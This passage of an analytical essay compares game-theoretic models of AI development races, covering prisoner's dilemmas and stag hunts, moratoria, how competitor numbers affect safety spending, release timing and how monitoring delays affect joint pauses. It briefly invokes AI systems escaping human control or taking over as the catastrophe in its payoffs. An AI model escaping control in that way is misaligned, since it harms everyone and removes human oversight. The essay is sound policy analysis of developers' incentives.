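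Abraham and colleagues describe their model as "mathematically neutral", which is fair in that its inequality can produce either game. The report does not estimate g, x or c, so the prisoner's dilemma in its title is one of two possible results, not a finding. But the model assumes that AGI is "guaranteed to be developed by exactly one country". If both countries are cautious, one of them still builds it, and each is equally likely to win. Cooperation therefore only means a slower race, because neither country can choose not to build.

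The catastrophic cost also arises only from haste. The baseline strategy leads to a type of AGI with lower risks, but the payoffs leave those risks out. A government that thought AGI too dangerous to build at any speed could not represent that belief by changing the numbers, because the model has no term for it. To their credit, Abraham and colleagues list two relevant assumptions that later work could relax: that AGI is certain, and that both countries perceive the risks in the same way. But a policymaker who relies on the word "neutral" may miss these caveats.

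In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round and earn income until AGI arrives. The report says that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the interim income then matters more. This is true only if restraint earns more of that income than acceleration does. If acceleration earns more, a long wait makes restraint harder. Acceleration seems at least as likely to earn more when companies sell each new model as soon as they have built it.

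Different actions and payoffs can produce another game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models the United States and China, measures their success by economic growth, and includes sabotage as one of the policies they can choose. Mutual cooperation would bring the most growth, but in a single round the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

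### A moratorium that still has a winner

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that states could have a selfish reason for a moratorium. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and if control is lost, both states lose C. The model assumes a 15 per cent risk of losing control from racing and none from pausing.

The model distinguishes four "strategic worlds" and gives formulas for the boundaries between them. When two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays a small part, both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, there are two equilibria, as in a stag hunt: both pause or both race. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world appears only when one state is ahead. The leader is likely to win without hurrying, so it pauses, while the laggard races because it would otherwise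 probably lose.

A state can have reason to pause alone in this model because it may still win. With these settings, a pausing state beats a racing rival about 18 per cent of the time, and its victory is perfectly safe. If both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, and each has an even chance. This fits the paper's description of pausing as a temporary halt for safety, but it isn't what most people mean by a moratorium. If a joint pause instead left nobody with superintelligence, and each state valued that no more than a safe defeat, C would have to exceed 5.7, rather than 1.6, for pausing to be the best reply to pausing. The threshold would be lower for states that preferred the status quo to a safe defeat.

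The 15 per cent figure is also a choice, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. Their median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 per cent, but they give higher figures for a wider class of disasters. The same number determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so the model cannot represent a race that is very dangerous but adds little speed.

The paper also argues that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Its evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but the thresholds depend on how C compares with the value of winning, and a government that becomes convinced of AI's power may raise its estimates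 of both. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence. This doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check the numbers carefully.

### Whose estimate of the danger counts

The calculations so far use a single p, which assumes that the two rivals agree about the danger. Suppose instead that A puts p at 5 per cent and B puts it at 20. With the stakes in the running example, A's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma and B's are those of a stag hunt, and if B knows this, both race. A joint pause requires both firms to put p above 10 per cent, so whether one is possible depends on the lower estimate. Persuading B that the danger is 50 per cent would not stop the race, because A's estimate would still be too low.

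Expert estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in a larger survey put the chance of disasters on that scale at 10 per cent or more. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, two well-informed people could agree about every payoff and still disagree about which game the firms are playing. If it is 99 times as bad, nearly all of these estimates would imply a stag hunt.

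However, the relevant estimates are those of the people who decide whether a laboratory pauses, and none of these researchers does. Optimists are presumably more likely than pessimists to found an AI company or stay at the head of one, so an average over the whole profession may overstate the leaders' p.

### What winning is worth

The threshold also depends on W. With D fixed at −9, the threshold is about 3 per cent when W is 0.3, 10 per cent when W is 1, and 25 per cent when W is 3.

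Those who favour racing usually assume that W is enormous, because the winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt this. They think a country may need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and that such a lead would be hard to get. Rivals could steal the leader's model, since no AI company can currently keep out a determined state. They could also sabotage its data centres or, in the extreme case, bomb them.

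The two philosophers make their case by revising a payoff table in steps. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and restraint against a racing rival 0. They first lower mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks of a race, which in their account include preventive war, a gradual loss of human control, and a takeover by AI. This leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Because they have doubts about a decisive advantage, they then lower racing alone to 3, level with mutual restraint. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks and might ease military tension, and this makes the game a stag hunt.

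Only the order of the numbers in the tables is meant to matter, so the tables can't show how likely or how bad a catastrophe has to be before the game changes, as the formula with p can. They do give a reason for each change, so a critic can accept the catastrophic risks and still dispute the benefits of cooperation. The tables seem to understate the argument they support, because the catastrophic risks lower the payoff only when both countries race. A lone racer could also lose control of its AI, and in the running example this danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

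Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, but they do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. If extinction is much worse, and a second racer makes it much more likely, a country whose rival races could do better by holding back than by racing too. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival does.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, uses a model of economic growth to examine the value of winning. A leading economy starts with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasts 3 to 24 months, and the model then tracks whether the gap closes. Thousands of simulations show two broad patterns. In some runs, imitation and the slow pace of investment bring the follower back towards parity. In others, a modest head start grows into lasting dominance, because wider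 use of AI improves the technology and the profits pay for more hardware. This can happen even without an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI.

Sytsma does not claim to know which pattern is more likely. Several of his parameters have no historical precedent, so he draws them from deliberately wide ranges. The share of simulations that end in dominance therefore reflects those ranges as much as the world. The model also leaves out misuse and loss of control. This matters little for the running example, because W is by definition the payoff when the winner keeps control. But W and p may well rise together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion, which might give one country a huge lead, would also make loss of control more likely. If so, an analyst cannot raise W to represent very powerful AI without also raising p.

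### If the other side wins

Many arguments for racing are about L. The fear that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum encounter most often among supporters of racing is that an authoritarian state would use its victory to dominate the world permanently. Surprisingly, L does not appear in the formula W/(W + |D|), because if the rival pauses, it cannot win, and how bad its victory would be makes no difference.

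L does affect how much A has to trust B. When p is 20 per cent, A needs to be 44 per cent sure that B will pause if L is −1, 62 per cent sure if L is −3, and 80 per cent sure if a rival's victory would be as bad as ruin (L = −9). Fear of B winning therefore gives A a reason to demand strong proof that B has paused, but not to reject a pause that both sides can verify. A has reason to reject a verifiable pause only if p is below the threshold, whatever the value of L.

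Leaders may also disagree more deeply about L than about p. Grace recounts an argument with friends about this. She suggests that any humans with a vast intelligence at their disposal would have a similar chance of creating a good future. Her friends answer that the other side might be more foolish and might lock in a bad version of its values, so who wins matters a great deal in the few futures where humanity survives. Neither Grace nor her friends cite evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence there could be.

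Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be fairly harmless may not see a dilemma. Suppose L is +0.5, because the loser would still benefit from the winner's medicines and technology. When p is 5 per cent, joint racing is worth about 0.26 to each firm, more than the 0 they get by pausing. Racing is then the best choice for each firm, and both do better than under a joint pause. Game theorists call this deadlock. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress appear to believe something like it, and describing their view as a prisoner's dilemma is wrong because they prefer joint racing to a joint pause.

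### Ruin and profit on one scale

All these calculations measure human extinction and commercial success on the same scale. Some people will find this absurd, and setting D at minus infinity does not solve the problem. Racing alone would then be infinitely bad at any p above zero, but so would pausing while the rival raced, and the model could not rank the two.

A narrower measure of success produces the opposite distortion. A company that counts only its own market value can't lose more than all of it, so for such a company extinction is no worse than bankruptcy. If winning would double its value, W equals |D| and the threshold is 50 per cent. Its chief executive, who also has a life and perhaps children to lose, may have a far lower threshold. The executive's threshold may also be higher, since Grace mentions people who hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to save them from dying of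 old age. For them W includes a much longer life, and a pause, which the model values at 0, could mean dying before the technology arrives.

The formula also makes the ratio of D to W look more independent of a leader's attitude to risk than it is. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the size of a payoff has meaning only through the gambles a person would accept. Saying that ruin is nine times as bad for a leader as winning is good means that the leader would be indifferent between the status quo and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of ruin. The 10 per cent threshold therefore restates the leader's attitude to risk. A minister who finds D and W meaningless could instead say what chance of ruining everyone they would accept in order to win if the rival had verifiably stopped.

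If the threshold is lower than the minister's estimate of p, the minister prefers a joint pause to racing alone, and the remaining problem is whether to trust the rival. If it is higher, trust won't help, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, would make the minister pause. If the model's assumptions hold, then two people who disagree about whether a pause is possible may really be disagreeing about p. The algebra can't be used to estimate p, the probability that an AI nobody has built yet will escape control. That estimate has to come from research on the systems themselves, and for now experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

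## Speed against safety: what models say about more competitors

The running example holds the catastrophe probability p fixed, so a firm can decide whether to race but not how carefully. Real developers also decide how much testing to do and which warnings to act on, and these decisions may depend on how many rivals they have. Governments can influence that number by encouraging mergers, restricting access to chips, or funding a laboratory of their own. Several formal models are relevant to whether having fewer developers would be safer, but their results do not all agree.

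### Capability minus safety

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

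A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose total safety (1), the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. Its expected payoff would be nearly 0.8, compared with 0.5 from letting the leader succeed. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4, where the follower no longer gains by overtaking. To win, the follower would then have to go below 0.2, for an expected payoff of at most 0.2, the same as it gets by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). At a safety level of 0.4, the leader's AI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

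More generally, if the leader's safety is s, its lead is Δ and the enmity is e, the follower gets (1 − e)s by losing and at most s − Δ by overtaking. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if that ratio is above 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent at maximum enmity and zero when enmity is 0.2 or less.

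The game also has riskier equilibria, which the paper does not discuss. For example, if the follower takes no precautions, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without falling behind. These equilibria are less plausible because the follower would regret winning at the safety level it chose.

Extra teams make this race more dangerous because they narrow the average gap between the best team and the next best. That gap is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams and μ is the whole range of capability, so it is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

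### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They think the second case is close to the situation in AI research, where organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is.

An ignorant team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n, so its expected loss is ε/n. The two balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). With more teams, each cuts safety further because its own safety level is less likely to be the winner's.

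The table gives the chance of disaster at maximum enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas. Giving up all precautions gives a team an advantage equal to half the range of capability when μ is 2, but only a tenth of the range when μ is 10.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
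| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In the model from "Racing to the Precipice", going from two teams to five usually raises the danger, sometimes enormously. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The paper still recommends encouraging groups to merge, because splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

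Its more surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. At high enmity, they are usually least safe when they know everyone's. But if both enmity and μ are low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. For example, with two teams and both quantities at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own.

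*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) traces the danger of public information in the original model to the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Under that assumption, two teams who discover they are close will abandon nearly all caution. If luck also affects who wins, public information has two opposite effects, because teams that find they are close compete harder and teams that find they are far apart compete less. When luck matters enough, the second effect is stronger and public information is safer than secrecy. Anyone who cites the original model as a reason for secrecy is therefore also assuming that tiny leads decide the race.

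The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. The danger grows as the loser's precautions matter more to safety, partly because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and partly because each team can rely on the other's caution instead of being careful itself.

### When the firms would rather nobody won

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replace the teams' random capabilities with budgets. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, they put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

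A small example with invented numbers, much simpler than the paper's model, shows how competition can make AGI a bad prospect for the firms racing to build it. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the risk of doom equals the share of the winner's budget spent on speed. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and doom is worth −9 to every firm. In equilibrium, each of two firms spends 4.8 per cent of its budget on speed, and AGI has an expected value of about 0.05 to each. With three firms, the share rises to 6.3 per cent and the expected value falls to −0.25.

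All three firms would now prefer that nobody built AGI, but none gains by giving up. A firm that spent nothing on speed would still face the danger from the other two, and its average payoff would fall to −0.56. The paper uses the term "critical market size" for the number of firms at which this change happens. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained the firms' reasoning in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026): "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same is true of the running example when p is 20 per cent.

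*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a bleaker conclusion. It argues that even a vast catastrophe deters nobody, because it would hit every player and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In the running example, D cancels in the same way when firm A compares racing with pausing against a racing rival. But this holds only if a firm's own choices don't affect the danger. If a firm can make its own system safer, the size of the disaster matters a great deal. In the invented example, raising that size from 9 to 99 would cut each of two firms' spending on speed from 4.8 to 0.5 per cent.

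In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below a critical size, and more dangerous if the market is above it. One explanation for the reversal is that firms in small markets expect to benefit from AGI, while firms in crowded markets expect to lose. A firm in a small market spends on speed partly to get AGI early. If all firms are rich, AGI will come early anyway, so the firm can shift some of its budget to safety. A firm in a crowded market has some reason to hold back and delay AGI, but that reason weakens if all firms are rich, because AGI will then come soon whatever the firm does.

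A government that restricts computing power may therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market but increase it in a small one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both speed and safety. The paper also finds that a cautious public project can help in some environments, even though it adds a competitor. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project would encourage private firms to be more careful, and a firm that could convincingly commit to going slower would lead its rivals to slow down too.

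One of the three economists had reached a different conclusion a year earlier about the effect of adding competitors. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) models players who choose how recklessly to pursue a prize. The danger appears as soon as there are two players, but adding more reduces the recklessness. One possible reason is that, with n players, matching the most reckless one gives a player only a one-in-n chance of the prize, so a player in a large field gives up less by refusing to match.

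### Strategies that spread by imitation

In the models so far, competitors calculate their best move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume instead that competitors copy whoever is doing well. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, came from biology and tracks which strategies spread through a population.

Pairs of developers race over a number of rounds for a large prize and earn a modest income along the way. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but with some probability it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. It may also be caught in any round and earn nothing for that round. A third type of developer starts out safe and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round.

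When the prize is near, it is much larger than the income from each round. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only if they avoid a setback, so everyone is better off being safe if the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. However, safe behaviour spreads only if it also does well when safe and unsafe developers meet, and the unsafe one always wins those races. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe developer and half against another unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, before multiplying by its speed and its chance of avoiding a setback, so safe behaviour has the advantage only if the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3s).

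If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. More teams enlarge the zone, because a bigger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins. Extending the same comparison to five teams raises the upper threshold from 78 to about 94 per cent.

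When the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more, and safe behaviour prevails. More teams still enlarge the dilemma zone, but it now contains developers who are too cautious and would earn more by taking risks. An extra competitor can therefore make either excessive risk or excessive caution more likely, depending on how close the prize is.

"Too cautious" here means only that caution lowers the developers' average earnings, which is how the model measures welfare. In the main version, a setback harms only the developer responsible. A supplement spreads the harm among all the competitors, which leaves the thresholds for a near prize unchanged, but it still omits harm to people outside the race. By the model's welfare measure, unsafe development is better when the prize is near and the risk of disaster is 30 per cent. That might be reasonable if the disaster is a failed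 product, but it would be indefensible if the disaster killed bystanders. The model also assumes that developers imitate the winners of earlier races, which is impossible if the race happens only once.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model when firms release a technology that already exists. Each of two firms can deploy immediately, or test privately and decide in the next period whether to deploy. If a firm's technology turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product early keeps most of the later market. The firms' risks are correlated, because many AI systems are built on the same few underlying models.

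Suppose the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 12 per cent chance that they are unsafe. The market is worth 1 in each period, an unsafe release costs 9, and tests always detect a danger. Under the paper's formulas, each firm's expected payoff is 0.44 if both test first and 0.34 if both release at once. Whether they test first or release at once depends on how much of the later market a firm keeps by going first.

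| Early firm's later share | It gets, releasing alone | The firm that waits gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.18 | Both release early |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.26 | Both wait or both release |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.35 | Both wait |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. The middle row is a stag hunt, in which a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call the stag hunt case a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

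Poor tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose the danger is 14 per cent, tests miss a fifth of unsafe technologies, and an early firm keeps 60 per cent of the later market. One firm's release would now reveal to both whether the technology is safe, so each would prefer the other to go first. If only one released, it would get 0.12 and the other would get 0.34. In equilibrium both wait and get 0.20 each. One firm's release would have raised their combined profit from 0.41 to 0.46, so judged by that profit, they wait too long.

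Waiting to release may be better for the public. Profit leaves out most of the harm to other people, and the paper finds that if this harm is large, society is usually best off when neither firm releases early. Free-riding on a rival's experiment also makes sense only if the harm is reversible. If a rival releases a system that escapes human control, nobody can learn from the mistake and then withdraw the product.

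The paper compares two competing firms with two that coordinate, roughly as they would after a merger. A merged firm would have no rival to beat to market, but it could still release too early if it paid too little for the harm it caused. In the paper's formula, the right liability is the total harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If the harm is 100 times the profit and consumers gain four times the profit, the firm should pay 20 times its profit.

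Reducing the number of underlying technologies, rather than the number of firms, can make a race more likely. If two firms build on the same model, they are more likely to both succeed and have to share the market, so each gains more from being first.

### Fewer developers, or only one

| Model | What competitors choose | Effect of more competitors | What can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
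| Armstrong and colleagues | Level of safety in a single race | Usually more danger | Private knowledge, when capability matters far more than risk-taking |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Division of resources between speed and safety | More danger | An entrant that puts safety first |
| Polborn | How recklessly to pursue a prize | Less recklessness after the second player | Having no rival at all |
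| Han and colleagues | Safe or unsafe development, by imitation | More cases of excessive risk | A distant prize, which brings excessive caution instead |
| Choi and colleagues | Release now or test first | Two rivals may release too early | Weak tests and a small reward for going first |

In all these models, rivalry can lead developers to take more risk than they would choose together, provided that being first is valuable enough and caution slows them down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism. Its stated contribution is to separate and measure three reasons for racing: impatience, the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest itself.

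The models differ on how having more than two competitors affects safety. In the Armstrong table, with μ at 2, a policy that replaced five developers with two would cut the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent if the developers knew everyone's capability. With μ at 10 and each developer knowing only its own capability, the same policy would raise the chance from 0.5 to 1.3 per cent. In Polborn's model, it would make the remaining developers more reckless. The case for a single developer is stronger on this narrow question, since a sole developer has nobody to beat, but none of the models accounts for the danger of giving one organisation so much power.

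Comparing models in this way tests how robust a result is. If the result holds under very different assumptions, it probably doesn't depend on any one of them. But the test covers only assumptions that differ between the models. If every model assumes that caution slows a developer down, their agreement is no evidence that it does. Han and colleagues turned to theory because there was too little data on the AI race, and agreement among models does not replace that data.

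### When safety also sells

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the Armstrong model, explicitly states the assumption these models share: higher safety standards are costly to implement and therefore slow a firm's AI development. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a careful firm also arrives later, losing a period in the market.

Some safety work may not slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the Armstrong model on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that teams may need to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world. The AI company Anthropic bases its "race to the top" strategy on a similar idea. It hopes to make safety a selling point, so that rivals have to match it. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, also on LessWrong, accepts that this sometimes works, as when customers complain that a model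 is unreliable and the company hurries to fix it.

In the Armstrong model, if total safety lowers a team's score by only a fraction t of the original amount, the score becomes c − ts and the leader's safety is its lead divided by te. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 then allows a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2 when t is one half. Dividing t by five has the same effect as multiplying μ by five. For five teams that know everyone's capability, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 22 per cent, a bigger improvement than removing three of the teams. If t is zero or negative, every team chooses total safety and the number of competitors makes no difference.

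That last case is too hopeful, because customers reward only some kinds of safety work. They notice when a model invents facts or deletes their files. They are much less likely to notice a small chance that a future model will escape control, and few would pay extra to reduce it. Companies will presumably do the profitable safety work without any encouragement. The remaining precautions do slow development, and the race models describe those fairly well. It would be a mistake to assume that all safety spending slows development, or that visible improvements in reliability mean competition is also reducing the risk of catastrophe.

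The strength of the trade-off therefore deserves at least as much study as the number of competitors. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft on races between states, listed it among the conditions that researchers had not studied enough. The strength of the trade-off should also be easier to estimate than enmity. A company can record how many weeks each precaution delays a release, and whether the precaution makes the product sell better or worse.

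## Timing, information and trust between rivals

In most of the models so far, each developer chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. Real developers revise their plans every few months and can see at least part of what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that he would prefer all the companies to pause together, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Without a government to enforce it, such an agreement depends on what each company can see of the others' actions and how soon it can respond.

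### Retaliation as a reason to pause

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round. Suppose firms A and B repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each follows a grim trigger, which means it pauses until the other firm races, then races in every later round. A gets 3 in each round if it keeps pausing, but if it races, it gets 4 once and 2 in every round after.

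Let δ be the weight A gives to the next round compared with this one. It reflects both A's patience and the chance of a next round. Pausing is worth 3/(1 − δ) and racing is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so pausing is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. Repetition can therefore sustain a pause, because each firm fears that if it races now, the other will race in later rounds.

The threat is weaker if B is slow to notice. If A can race for n rounds before B responds, δⁿ must be at least one half, so the required δ rises to 0.71 for two rounds and 0.87 for five. The threat disappears if both firms know which round is the last. Neither can retaliate after that round, so both race in it, which removes the reason to pause in the round before, and so on back to the start. An AI race could have such a last round if the winner gained an irreversible lead, though restraint can survive if the firms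 don't know when the end will come.

Pausing is only one of many equilibria that the folk theorem allows. In this game, a firm can hold its rival's average payoff down to 2 but no lower. If the firms are patient enough, then for any pattern of play that gives both of them more than 2 on average, some equilibrium produces the same average payoffs. For example, A might race in every third round while B always pauses. A then averages 3.33 and B only 2.33, but B accepts this because a permanent race would give it 2. A permanent race is also an equilibrium. The model alone is therefore not enough to predict whether the firms will show restraint, exploit each other or race.

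One response is to look for limits that hold in every equilibrium.

### How far two watchful firms would go

*Racing to Ruin* takes this approach. Its two firms advance a technology at the same constant speed until they decide to stop. A firm that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning profits from what it has built. Those profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can occur only while at least one firm is still advancing. The rate at which it may occur, called the hazard, depends only on the more advanced technology. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

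A firm that continues for another moment raises all its future profits by a small percentage but risks losing them all. It should therefore stop when this risk, called the hazard, exceeds the proportional growth in profit. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to derive two bounds on how far the more advanced firm will go. The lower bound is the point where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. The upper bound is the point where the hazard equals the proportional growth in profit from pulling ahead of a rival that is level with the firm.

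An example with invented numbers, calculated here from the paper's formulas, shows how far apart the bounds can be. The firms divide a fixed total profit. A firm with technology x, facing a rival with technology y, gets the share e^(kx)/(e^(kx) + e^(ky)), where k = 0.4. The hazard at technology t is ht, where h = 0.02.

When the firms are level, pulling ahead raises a firm's profit at the rate k/2, or 0.2. The hazard reaches 0.2 at t = k/(2h) = 10, which is the upper bound. A monopolist's profit grows more slowly, at k/(e^(kt) + 1), because it already has most of the market. The hazard reaches that rate at about t = 3.7, which is the lower bound.

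Since the total profit is fixed and racing risks disaster, the two firms together would do best to stop at 0. But that isn't an equilibrium, because if B stopped at 0, A would continue alone to 3.7 and take 81 per cent of the profit. The chance of disaster is 13 per cent on the way to 3.7 and 63 per cent on the way to 10.

The proof of the upper bound works backwards. Suppose both firms have reached 10 and B stops. If A continued, its profit would grow at 0.2 at most, and more slowly as its share rose, while the hazard would start at 0.2 and increase. So A stops too. Now suppose both firms are still active at 10. A knows that if it stops, B will see this and stop immediately, leaving A with half the profit and no further danger. Continuing would be worse for A, because pulling ahead would not justify the risk even if B stood still, and any progress by B would only reduce A's profit. So neither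 firm goes past 10 in any equilibrium. A does not need a promise from B if it knows that B will notice and respond rationally.

The lower bound holds because the last active firm has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. Under the paper's assumptions, a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress.

With these numbers, the firms don't reach 10 in any equilibrium. A firm does better by stopping slightly earlier, because its rival then stops earlier too. If the firms discount the future at 10 per cent per unit of time, there is an equilibrium in which A stops at about 7.2 and B at about 8.1. The chance of disaster by then is 48 per cent. A's expected payoff is about a third lower than if neither firm had started, and B's is about a quarter lower.

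A more dangerous technology can make this race safer. Doubling h halves the upper bound to 5 and cuts the chance of disaster on the way there from 63 to 39 per cent. But this holds only if both firms know the hazard and stopping removes it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after the firms stop, as it might if a finished system could still escape control. The firms then respond to how fast the danger is growing, not how high it is. A severe but constant danger doesn't stop the race, and firms that already face a high risk have little left to lose.

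### When news travels slowly

The backward proof fails if B might not notice that A has stopped. In a second version of the model, a random delay passes before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, A's technology stands still while B's advances, and the danger continues.

The paper illustrates this with a technology whose hazard is constant and already high enough that both firms should stop at once. Measured relative to current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm in this example, and racing forever is worth 1.18. Racing forever makes disaster eventually certain, but it is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. The firms could still stop together, but nothing in the model ensures that they will.

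This threshold is surprisingly lenient. At a delay of 15, A is indifferent between stopping and racing, even though there is a 94 per cent chance that disaster would strike before B noticed that A had stopped. In this example, joint safety is worth so much more than racing that a 6 per cent chance of it is enough. The threshold would be stricter if racing were more profitable or less dangerous.

Faster news eliminates the equilibrium in which the firms race forever, but it doesn't make them stop promptly. They are in a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to stop first because the firm that stops second ends up with the better technology. When news travels fast, the wait is short because the lead to be gained is small while the danger to both firms continues. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with sufficiently fast detection, the firms' expected overshoot past the upper bound shrinks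 roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

### A rival who may never stop

In the first two versions, each firm knows that the other is rational. In the third, each firm may be what economists call a crazy type, which never stops whatever happens. A firm that sincerely thought the danger was tiny would also behave this way. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

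When trust is low, both firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. When trust is high, a rational firm gains by stopping first if it thinks its rival is still holding out, since a rational rival will follow. At levels in between, rational firms may all stop at once or never stop. The table shows the boundaries between these cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with the same illustrative numbers as before.

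| Average delay | Below this trust, every equilibrium is a race to ruin | Above this trust, stopping first can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The middle column rises and then falls as the delay shortens. If trust is 8 per cent, rational firms can stop together when the average delay is 4, but they always race if better monitoring cuts it to 2. They can stop together again only when the delay falls to about 0.5.

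Two firms due to stop on the same day can each be tempted to wait and check that the other has stopped. If detection is slow, waiting is risky because the danger continues until the news arrives. Faster detection reduces that risk, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. Very fast detection solves the problem by making it attractive to stop first, because a rational rival will respond before much harm can be done.

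Even high trust doesn't guarantee that the firms will stop racing. With a delay of 2 and trust of 50 per cent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows up to a 4 per cent chance that two rational firms will race forever.

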